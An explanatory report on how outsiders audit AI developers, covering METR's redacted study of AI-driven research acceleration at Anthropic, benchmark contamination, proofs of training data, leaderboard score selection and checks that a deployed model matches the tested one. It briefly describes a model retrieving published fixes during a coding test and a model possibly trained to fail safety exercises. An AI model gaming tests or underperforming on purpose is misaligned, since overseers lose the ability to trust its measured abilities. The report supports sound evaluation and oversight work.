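METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything would soon slow it down. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, historical figures on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, computing power by area of work, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff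 on topics the two sides had agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share even with METR.

METR's central estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 that number had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year had brought roughly as much progress as the previous two. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October.

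More broadly, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but was very uncertain about this estimate. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this and had changed its mind several times about possible bottlenecks.

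METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR explains that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

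METR warned that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important, because they cannot weigh the hidden evidence themselves. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

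The roadmap argument is good, since a description of the most effective research methods would be useful to any competitor. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had commercial reasons to hide the same material. An outsider cannot tell which passages Anthropic would have removed on safety grounds alone.

### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for managing severe risks, includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automation by AI, rather than more computing power or other inputs, must also plausibly explain the acceleration.

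In a filing for its share sale that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's public report that the company had probably met it already. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted report.

METR's evidence is relevant to the second condition. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. That is less than double, but the condition as Cotra summarises it requires only that AI plausibly explain the acceleration.

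The first condition is more open to dispute. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above two. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which may improve faster than the "overall" capabilities in the policy. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. The policy instead compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained earlier rate. But a company meets the condition if it merely *expects* to reach double that rate. "May imminently meet" is close to stating such an expectation, so Cotra's reading of the policy seems more natural, although the visible evidence does not settle the question.

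In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After comparing the public risk report with a private version and other internal data, METR also said that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

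McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its policy. To settle the dispute, Anthropic would have to state in that analysis which earlier period it uses for comparison and how it measures overall progress, because an estimate against a different baseline could differ from METR's without contradicting it.

### Reading a redacted report

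A reader of a redacted report can take each conclusion in turn and ask what would remain of it without the auditor's word.

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can examine | What the reader takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark progress is about 1.9 times faster | The estimate and its interval; the performance of released models | The scores of models that nobody outside can run |
| Growth in computing power did not cause this | METR's stated confidence | Anthropic's internal computing figures |
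| AI caused most of the acceleration | Summaries of interviews and surveys | How METR weighed these against evidence it cannot show |
| No serious bottleneck is in sight | METR's statement that it is not confident | Almost everything, since Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks |
| The public risk report understated the acceleration | The public report | The private version and the other data |

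Public evidence can support a different conclusion from the full evidence. Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, one could argue that ability jumped once and otherwise improved steadily. That argument is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included, but readers cannot test those models.

When a developer redacts an auditor's report, the conclusion can be more trustworthy than the published evidence. Anthropic chose which evidence readers would see, so that evidence is a selected sample, but it did not choose METR's main conclusions, which METR based on nearly everything it had read. If the developer controlled the conclusion too, readers would have much less reason to believe the conclusion or the evidence.

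Some of an auditor's findings are also easier to trust than others. METR could establish from records that Anthropic trained three new models in four months, and a competent auditor would rarely get that wrong. Deciding whether AI caused 80% of an acceleration requires judgement, so equally competent people could differ. METR's staff did disagree among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. They had not expected to find a marked acceleration, but most of those on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence. This is some reason to think that the hidden evidence was strong.

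An auditor also deserves more trust if it has published bad news about a company whose cooperation it needs. METR (2026) did this in May, when it published a review of Anthropic's previous risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

The same method works for the intrusion claim. If the auditor publishes that the model completed 3 of the 181 exercises but redacts the transcripts, the bank can still compare the count with the agreed limit of four. If the developer redacts the count too, the bank has only the auditor's verdict and must judge that verdict by how often auditors of that kind pass false claims.

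### What can make up for hidden evidence

A second auditor could read the unredacted report under the same confidentiality terms and publish whether it agrees. Suppose a conclusion has a 50% chance of being correct before any audit, and each auditor independently judges such conclusions correctly 80% of the time. One auditor's support raises the probability to 80%, and a second auditor's agreement raises it to 94%. If the second auditor disagrees, the probability returns to 50%, and the reader knows not to rely on either auditor. A second auditor that just follows the first adds nothing, and two auditors who see files prepared by the same staff may miss the same problems.

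This remedy would suit the METR case well, because the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways. It need not cost much if the second auditor reads only the redacted parts. But somebody other than the developer should choose that auditor. For Anthropic's risk reports, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could do so, since Anthropic set it up to help hold the company to its mission. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust can request an outside review of the report but had not requested one for the August edition.

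An auditor could also send the full report to a regulator, which could act on evidence too dangerous to publish. Anthropic compared METR's position inside the company to that of the examiners whom banking regulators station in large banks. But those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it does, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can only publish.

Illinois has not gone that far, since its attorney general will get only the redacted copy of each audit. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. A plaintiff can also ask a court to order the release of internal records, even ones an evaluator has agreed to keep secret. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over what he called a "loss of control". A regulator also needs staff who can understand the material and protect it. If an agency leaked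 Anthropic's research methods, it would do the damage that McCandlish warned about.

The easiest remedy is to let evaluators disagree publicly with redactions, which Anthropic has accepted for its two higher tiers. An evaluator can say that a redaction was unjustified without revealing what was redacted. It can also say that redactions were justified, as METR did in October 2025 when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models. But an auditor that hopes to be invited back may be slow to complain, and if it does complain, readers still cannot tell who is right.

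Clear categories make such disputes easier to judge. In the acceleration study, Anthropic could remove anything non-public, so METR had no rule to appeal to. Under the October terms, Anthropic has to place each redaction in a narrow category, and METR can object that a redaction does not fit its category. The effect of this change will depend on how Anthropic defines categories such as model architecture, which could arguably cover many facts about how it trains models.

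A reader can also draw an adverse inference, assuming that hidden evidence is unfavourable to whoever hid it. Courts sometimes allow this when a party destroys documents. Suppose the bank thinks the intrusion claim is 80% likely to be true, and that developers redact the test transcripts in 40% of cases when the claim is true and 60% when it is false. Seeing a redaction should then lower the bank's confidence to about 73%. If developers redacted in only 10% of cases when the claim is true, it should fall to 40%. The inference is therefore strong only where honest developers seldom have a reason to redact, which is more likely when the categories of permitted redaction are narrow.

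In the Anthropic case, it is hard even to tell what an adverse inference would be. McCandlish said the hidden material concerned what was driving the acceleration, so it probably supports the finding that progress is fast. That finding might alarm a safety regulator but please an investor.

The most useful arrangement would limit redactions to a short list of grounds, have the auditor publish an opinion on each redaction, and give a public authority a full copy. A second auditor is worth the expense when the conclusion depends heavily on judgement. Some results may not need these measures, because cryptography can prove certain facts without revealing the underlying data, as a later section explains.

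### What staff can add

Records contain only what somebody decided to write down. Suppose an engineer tells the auditor that her team ran an extra batch of intrusion exercises in October, that the model completed twelve of them, and that nobody put the batch in the report. The auditor could not have learned this from the files the developer supplied.

The engineer can have such a conversation only if she can reach the auditor without her managers knowing. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Apollo's arrangement at OpenAI gives less protection. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with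 bad news would have to let the company know she wanted to talk.

Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators at OpenAI seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. With Slack access, evaluators could see what employees tell each other when no auditor is asking. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to more employees.

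Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before it publishes an employee's account. This rule helps guard against error, because employees can misremember, repeat rumours or see only part of a project, but it also lets OpenAI delay or block a true and damaging account. As a safeguard, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm an account and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers should take a reported refusal seriously, especially if the underlying fact would be easy to check.

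The auditor's other option is to establish the fact independently, which requires access to the relevant records. In the invented case, it could search the test database for the October batch and publish what it found without mentioning the engineer, but not if the contract covered only tests from November. A developer that wants staff testimony to count should let the auditor follow leads beyond the models and dates in the original agreement.

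Staff report events much more reliably than they estimate quantities. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed is not the company's. The polls and METR's estimate of a doubling can both be roughly right. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

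## Tracing where training data and test results came from

Transcripts and interviews can show how a model behaved in a test, but may not show whether it had seen the test before. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, inflates the model's score. To judge how likely contamination is, an auditor needs to know the data's provenance, meaning where it came from and what the developer did to it.

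### How a test gets into training data

A developer can contaminate a model with test material without meaning to. Text scraped from the web may include the test, or a forum where people discuss the answers. A company that licenses its archive to developers may not know everything in it. Developers also train models on other models' outputs, which can include test material if the earlier model was trained on it. Some training data consists of practice tasks, whose writers may have imitated a well-known test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting the original questions doesn't end contamination, because paraphrases and fragments of solutions can remain.

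Anyone can inspect the training data for the model Olmo 3, which its developers filtered for test questions in the usual way. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reports that one of the training datasets still contained at least 49.5% of the questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word. The Olmo team, which had been reporting ZebraLogic scores, has since fixed the error. Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders could not find a similar mistake in the same way.

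Contamination usually makes a developer's claim look stronger, but not always. If the model in the intrusion claim had trained on solutions to the exercises, it would complete more of them, so a success rate below 5% would be even more convincing. For that claim, the auditor should worry more that the developer trained the model to refuse or fail exercises like those in the test, while leaving it able to break into other networks.

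### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Developers usually look for shared runs of text, because a search for whole questions would miss a copy with one changed comma. OpenAI looked for 13 words in a row when it trained GPT-3, and for matching strings of 50 characters when it trained GPT-4. This method takes little compute and catches most plain copies, but it can miss a paraphrase that gives away the answer without repeating a long run of the question's text.

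Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such searches miss. They converted all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data, and 1% of the much larger collection it was trained on first, into embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. For each test question, an AI judge decided whether the closest training examples posed the same task or supplied the key idea. They found at least one such duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises. No single one of the developers' published filtering methods removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the methods together removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

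The researchers call their figures lower bounds because the judge missed many partial matches. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the unrelated pairs in a sample checked by hand. At that error rate, with 100 candidates per question, the judge would find a false duplicate for nearly every question. A second, stronger judge re-examined the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors, but the share of questions with a duplicate is still less certain than "lower bound" suggests.

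Some of these duplicates also may not count as contamination. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain one. The duplication matters to a reader who takes the score as evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems, but not to a company that wants a model to write routine functions. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025), which studies artificially generated training data, distinguishes exact copies, paraphrases, problems of a similar type and examples that share only a pattern of reasoning. Contamination of the last kind is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning.

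Spiesberger and colleagues tested how much duplicates matter by splitting tests in half, training Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half, and testing it on both. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Training on text that was only similar to the questions barely changed accuracy. Accuracy on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points when duplicates made up only four in 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data.

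That last result combines a realistic rate with an unrealistic case, because the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. They also concluded that the gains did not carry over to other puzzles. However, Olmo scored close to chance on the comparison test, so the test might have missed a real improvement.

Test authors can make their files easier to find in training data by adding a canary string, a long random marker, to each one. Developers can then exclude any document that contains it. If a model can recite the string, it has almost certainly trained on a document that included it. If it can't, the auditor learns little, because someone may have copied the questions to another website without the string. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for these strings and that test authors protect their files with passwords.

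### Asking the model what it remembers

An auditor without access to the training data can check whether the model remembers the order of the questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses tests whose questions could have appeared in any order. A model that has never seen such a test should find the published order no more likely than a shuffled one. The auditor measures the probability that the model gives to the test in its published order and in, say, 999 random orders. If the published order comes first, the chance of that happening without contamination is

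p = 1 ÷ (999 + 1) = 0.1%

The method worked on models with as few as 1.4 billion parameters (weights), on tests of only 1,000 questions, and on tests that appeared just a few times in the training data. It found little evidence of contamination in four popular models. But when *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied it to several open models with about 7 billion parameters, it flagged all of them for contamination except one version of Google's Gemma. The two studies used different tests and models, so both results can be right.

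The auditor needs grey-box access because the calculation uses the model's probabilities. A positive result is strong evidence that the model was trained on the test, but a negative result does not rule out training on paraphrases of the test or on a copy in a different order.

Another approach is to get the model to reveal the answers. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem gives the model a bug report and the code, and hidden tests check the fix it writes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company gave GPT-5 each problem with its correct fix and let it question three other models for up to 15 turns. Separate models judged how much the three revealed and checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Researchers then reviewed the strongest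 examples.

All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced fixes or problem text that they could only have seen in training. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the problem's text and the fix, including line numbers. This proves that the models had seen some of the 500 problems, but not how many.

OpenAI also examined the tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of those 82 problems had hidden tests that required details or features that were not in the bug report. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

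Faults like this increase the advantage a model gets from contamination, because a model that has memorized the original fix will pass, while one that writes an equally good fix may not. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it referred to the version of the software that had introduced the missing detail. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test in February 2026.

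OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning had found less contamination there, and no model could recite a complete fix. But in July OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that automated checks, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit, estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

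These faults in the tasks make the scores hard to interpret, though they are not evidence of contamination. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 249 were broken, only 482 were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In about 69 of the broken tasks, the main fault was weak tests, which could let a bad fix through. At least 36 passes must therefore have come on tasks with other main faults, such as tests that were too strict. Memory, luck and good guesses could all explain those passes, and readers cannot tell from the score which did.

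A model may also look up the answer during the test. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that the coding company Cursor studied successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max. In 63% of them, the model had retrieved the published fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these second-hand figures are right, attempts that used a retrieved fix made up about 55 percentage points of the original score, but blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14. The model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without retrieval, but Cursor had to rerun the test with retrieval blocked to show this.

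### New questions and private ones

A model cannot have trained on a question that did not exist when its training ended. An auditor can write new questions, or rewrite old ones with different names and numbers, and compare the scores. Suppose a model gets 80% of 200 old questions right but 70% of 200 new ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 questions of each kind, the interval would include zero. The gap may also arise because the new questions are harder, so the auditor should give both sets to people, or to an older model that has seen neither.

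Even this comparison can miss contamination. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of the MBPP problems, its score rose by 2 points on that half and by 7 points on the other. An auditor who treated the second half as new questions would have found no sign of contamination, although the training had inflated both scores. New questions have to differ from the old ones in kind as well as in wording. For the intrusion claim, they could include types of network and weakness that do not appear in any published exercise.

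Keeping a test private protects it for longer. But if the model runs on the developer's computers, the questions pass through the developer's systems, so the contract should forbid the developer from storing or using them. Readers also have to trust whoever holds the test, which was a problem with FrontierMath.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. Many people assumed that no AI company had access to the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said solved 25% of them, and Epoch publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* then drew attention to the funding, and by 21 January 2025 Fortune had covered the dispute in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking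 scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising and for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying.

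Tamay, from Epoch, admitted in the forum discussion that this was a mistake and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the 25% score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But commenters pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and keeping whatever raises the score.

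The 50 reserved problems help, but a set that small can reveal only a large discrepancy. A model that solves 25% of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 13% to 37%. OpenAI could also have paid mathematicians to solve them, since it would have the questions. Epoch has since become more open about its income, and its *Our funding* lists funders with dates and amounts.

One of the mathematicians asked how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept its promise, even if the promise were in writing. An auditor would need proof of what the model had trained on.

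### Proving what went into training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes proof-of-training-data, a way for a developer to prove what data it trained a model on. The developer gives a trusted verifier its data, its code and a series of checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether that data could have produced the model.

The developer must first fix the data. It computes a hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It then combines all the hashes with a random number of its own to produce a seed:

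s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items of data, and ∘ means joining the results end to end. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. If the developer later removes an embarrassing document from its list, the seed and the entire order change, so the checkpoints will no longer match the reported training run.

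The verifier recomputes the seed and checks the starting weights and the order. It also uses the fact that models briefly remember recent training data unusually well. For an item d and a checkpoint W, the researchers measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped the data or invented the checkpoint. Finally, the verifier repeats a few stretches of training and checks that it arrives at nearly the same weights. Small differences are normal because of noise in the hardware.

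When the verifier samples 1% of the data, the seed and memory checks use about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training. Repeating stretches of training takes additional computing power. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the method detected forged records that joined two training runs, contained fabricated intermediate checkpoints or listed data the model had not been trained on.

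The method is much weaker at detecting secret additions, which are what an auditor checking for contamination needs to find. The verifier cannot test for data it doesn't know exists. Repeating the right stretch of training would expose the addition, but Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches. A thousand test questions of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) would make up less than 0.01% of the data in their GPT-2 run. The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because those attempts do not exist before training.

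*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses the problem of additions by recording every step of training. A program runs alongside training and fingerprints the data and the weights before and after each step. It links each record to the previous one so that nobody can change an old record unnoticed, and it replays random steps to check them. The verifier can then ask whether the model trained on a particular text. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the program slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%.

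The fast version depends on the developer being unable to tamper with the recording program, which runs on the developer's own computers. It also compares only exact text, so it could confirm that an exercise was absent word for word, but a paraphrase would have a different fingerprint. The auditor would still need to search the data by meaning. The leading commercial models also have far more than 2 billion parameters.

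When an auditor replays only part of a training run, *OVIG* (2026) chooses the steps using a public random number that appears only after the developer has submitted its evidence, so the developer cannot falsify only the steps that will go unchecked. An auditor who replays 1% of the steps has a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 300 steps, but only about a 10% chance if the developer falsified ten.

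Replaying also requires records that developers may not keep. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which covers fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), explains that the auditor needs both a saved model and the internal state of the training software, including its random numbers and its position in the data.

Cryptography could in principle let a developer prove how it trained a model while keeping the data secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system in which the developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers an auditor's questions about both. The auditor could ask whether the data contains test questions. But Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say that proving the full training process takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. They instead prove how well a finished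 model predicts texts that the auditor specifies. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the operations they covered took 131 seconds to prove. This lets an auditor trust the measurement without seeing the weights, but it does not show what the model trained on.

Developers can already keep simple tamper-evident records. The training ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) links the data to the finished model through a chain of hashes. An auditor can use it to confirm that nobody has changed the records since they were made, but not that the training happened as described. Developers that refuse to hand over their data could let the auditor repeat parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses this option for governments.

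### Choosing which results to publish

Even when the training data is known, a test result can mislead if the developer ran the test many times and published the best score. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons and found that some developers had tested many private versions of their models, including Meta, which tested 27 in the period before it released Llama 4.

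The researchers also submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from the leaderboard's operators, correctly points out that the confidence intervals for the identical models overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. But a developer can exploit that noise if it may choose the higher score. If it submits 27 identical models and each score has a 95% interval of plus or minus 20 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average.

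The size of the real effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent results, giving about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. It also argued that finding the best version is useful, because that version may really be better. But readers can't tell from LMArena's figure how much of any particular score is due to luck.

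LMArena said its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that it published scores only for models the developer released. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replied that this did not address the main problem, that companies could test dozens of versions and publish only the best. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, developers may still test several versions, but a score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. Fresh votes remove the benefit of a lucky score, but readers still don't know how many versions the developer tried, so they cannot tell how heavily it tuned the model to the leaderboard.

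Private testing also gives developers training data, because they see the questions users ask. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of leaderboard data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about the leaderboard itself. It is still good evidence that training on one kind of question can greatly improve a model's score on similar ones.

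The researchers recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Several of them disclosed that they work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. Publishing every score is a good rule for safety tests too. If a developer ran the intrusion exercises on eight checkpoints, the auditor should see all eight results before judging the one in the claim.

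### A provenance record an auditor could demand

The auditor can ask the developer for the following record and decide in advance what to conclude from any gap.

| Item | Who can confirm it | What to conclude if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data, including licensed data, other models' outputs and practice tasks | Suppliers, from their contracts; the auditor, by sampling the files | The model may have seen any test that was public before training ended |
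| Hashes of the data and checkpoints, dated during training | An outside party that received them at the time | The developer could have edited the data list afterwards |
| Full training state at selected checkpoints | The auditor, by replaying randomly chosen stretches | The account of the training rests on the developer's word |
| Method and results of the search for test questions | The auditor, by repeating it and adding a search by meaning | Copies and paraphrases may both remain |
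| Training aimed at the behaviour under test | Engineers in interviews; reward records | Good behaviour may not extend beyond the test |
| Dates when the authors wrote and published the test | The test's authors | Assume that the test is older than the training data |
| Who paid for the test, and who holds the questions and answers | The test's authors and funder, in signed statements | Treat it as the developer's own test |
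| Every run of the test, including private versions and abandoned attempts | Computing logs; the outside laboratory or leaderboard | The published score may be the best of an unknown number |
| Complete transcripts, including files and websites the model opened | The auditor, by reading a random sample | The model may have looked up the answers |
| An independent review of the questions and scoring | Specialists whom the developer did not choose | Disregard small differences between scores |

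Gaps in the record can have innocent causes. A developer may have finished training before anyone asked for hashes, or a supplier may have gone out of business. The auditor should narrow the conclusion to what the remaining evidence supports. For example, if the auditor cannot rule out that a model was trained on a public programming test, they can still certify that the model achieved its score, but not that it would do as well on new problems.

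For the intrusion claim, the auditor can avoid relying on much of this record by writing the 1,000 exercises and drawing the 181 for the test only after the developer has given it a hash of the final model. Nobody can then have trained that model on those exercises, either to solve them or to fail them. The auditor still has to make the exercises different enough from published ones and confirm that the model it tests matches the hash.

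## Checking which model was tested and whether the test drew out its abilities

A hash can identify the model tested in the intrusion exercises. But the bank buys a service over the internet and cannot see which model answers its requests. Even if the tested model answers them, it may behave differently for customers than it did for the auditor.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of a product that behaved differently under test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken in diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the laboratory test allowed. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars detected the official test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. About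 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The car the regulators tested ran the same software as every car on the road, so they would have found nothing wrong by checking whether the cars matched. An auditor of an AI model therefore has to confirm that the tested model is the deployed one, and separately ask whether the test brought out what that model can do.

AI developers have also had one version of a model tested and released another. In April 2025, Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in Chatbot Arena, where it ranked second. The public version later placed 32nd.

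### Comparing what two models write

If the auditor kept 250 of the tested model's answers, it can send the same prompts to the public service and check whether one model could have written both sets of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the two sources give every possible answer to every prompt with the same probability.

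The test measures how alike two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they match. It then combines three averages:

difference = likeness of two reference answers + likeness of two service answers − 2 × likeness of one of each

If the sources are identical, the three averages are equal apart from chance, and the difference is about zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two service answers at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer at 10. The difference is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. To check whether chance could produce a difference of 6, the auditor mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times and recalculates the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the random splits reach 6, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the sources are identical.

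Gao and colleagues first tried the test on open models that they had altered themselves, by compressing the weights or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, it caught the alteration in a median of 77.4% of trials. It could also detect a small amount of further training, even when that training used computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. They then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each check cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded one of the companies, Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

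A pass is only moderate evidence that the models are the same, since at this sample size the test misses nearly a quarter of typical changes. The test is much less likely to detect a small change in numerical precision. It detected every swap between unrelated models but only about 75% of swaps between some members of the Llama family, and a developer quietly replacing a model would probably use a closely related one. The test also covers only the prompts the auditor sends. Prompts from Wikipedia may not reveal a change that affects only requests about network security, so an auditor checking the intrusion claim should include some security questions.

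Failing the test doesn't show that a service is less safe. The provider may have compressed the model to save money, with little effect on the behaviour the claim describes. In the study, the size of the difference the test measured between two services was only moderately related to the gap between their scores on programming tasks. A failure may also be a false alarm. An auditor who runs the test every month with a 1% false-alarm rate has about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, so they should repeat a failed test before accusing anyone.

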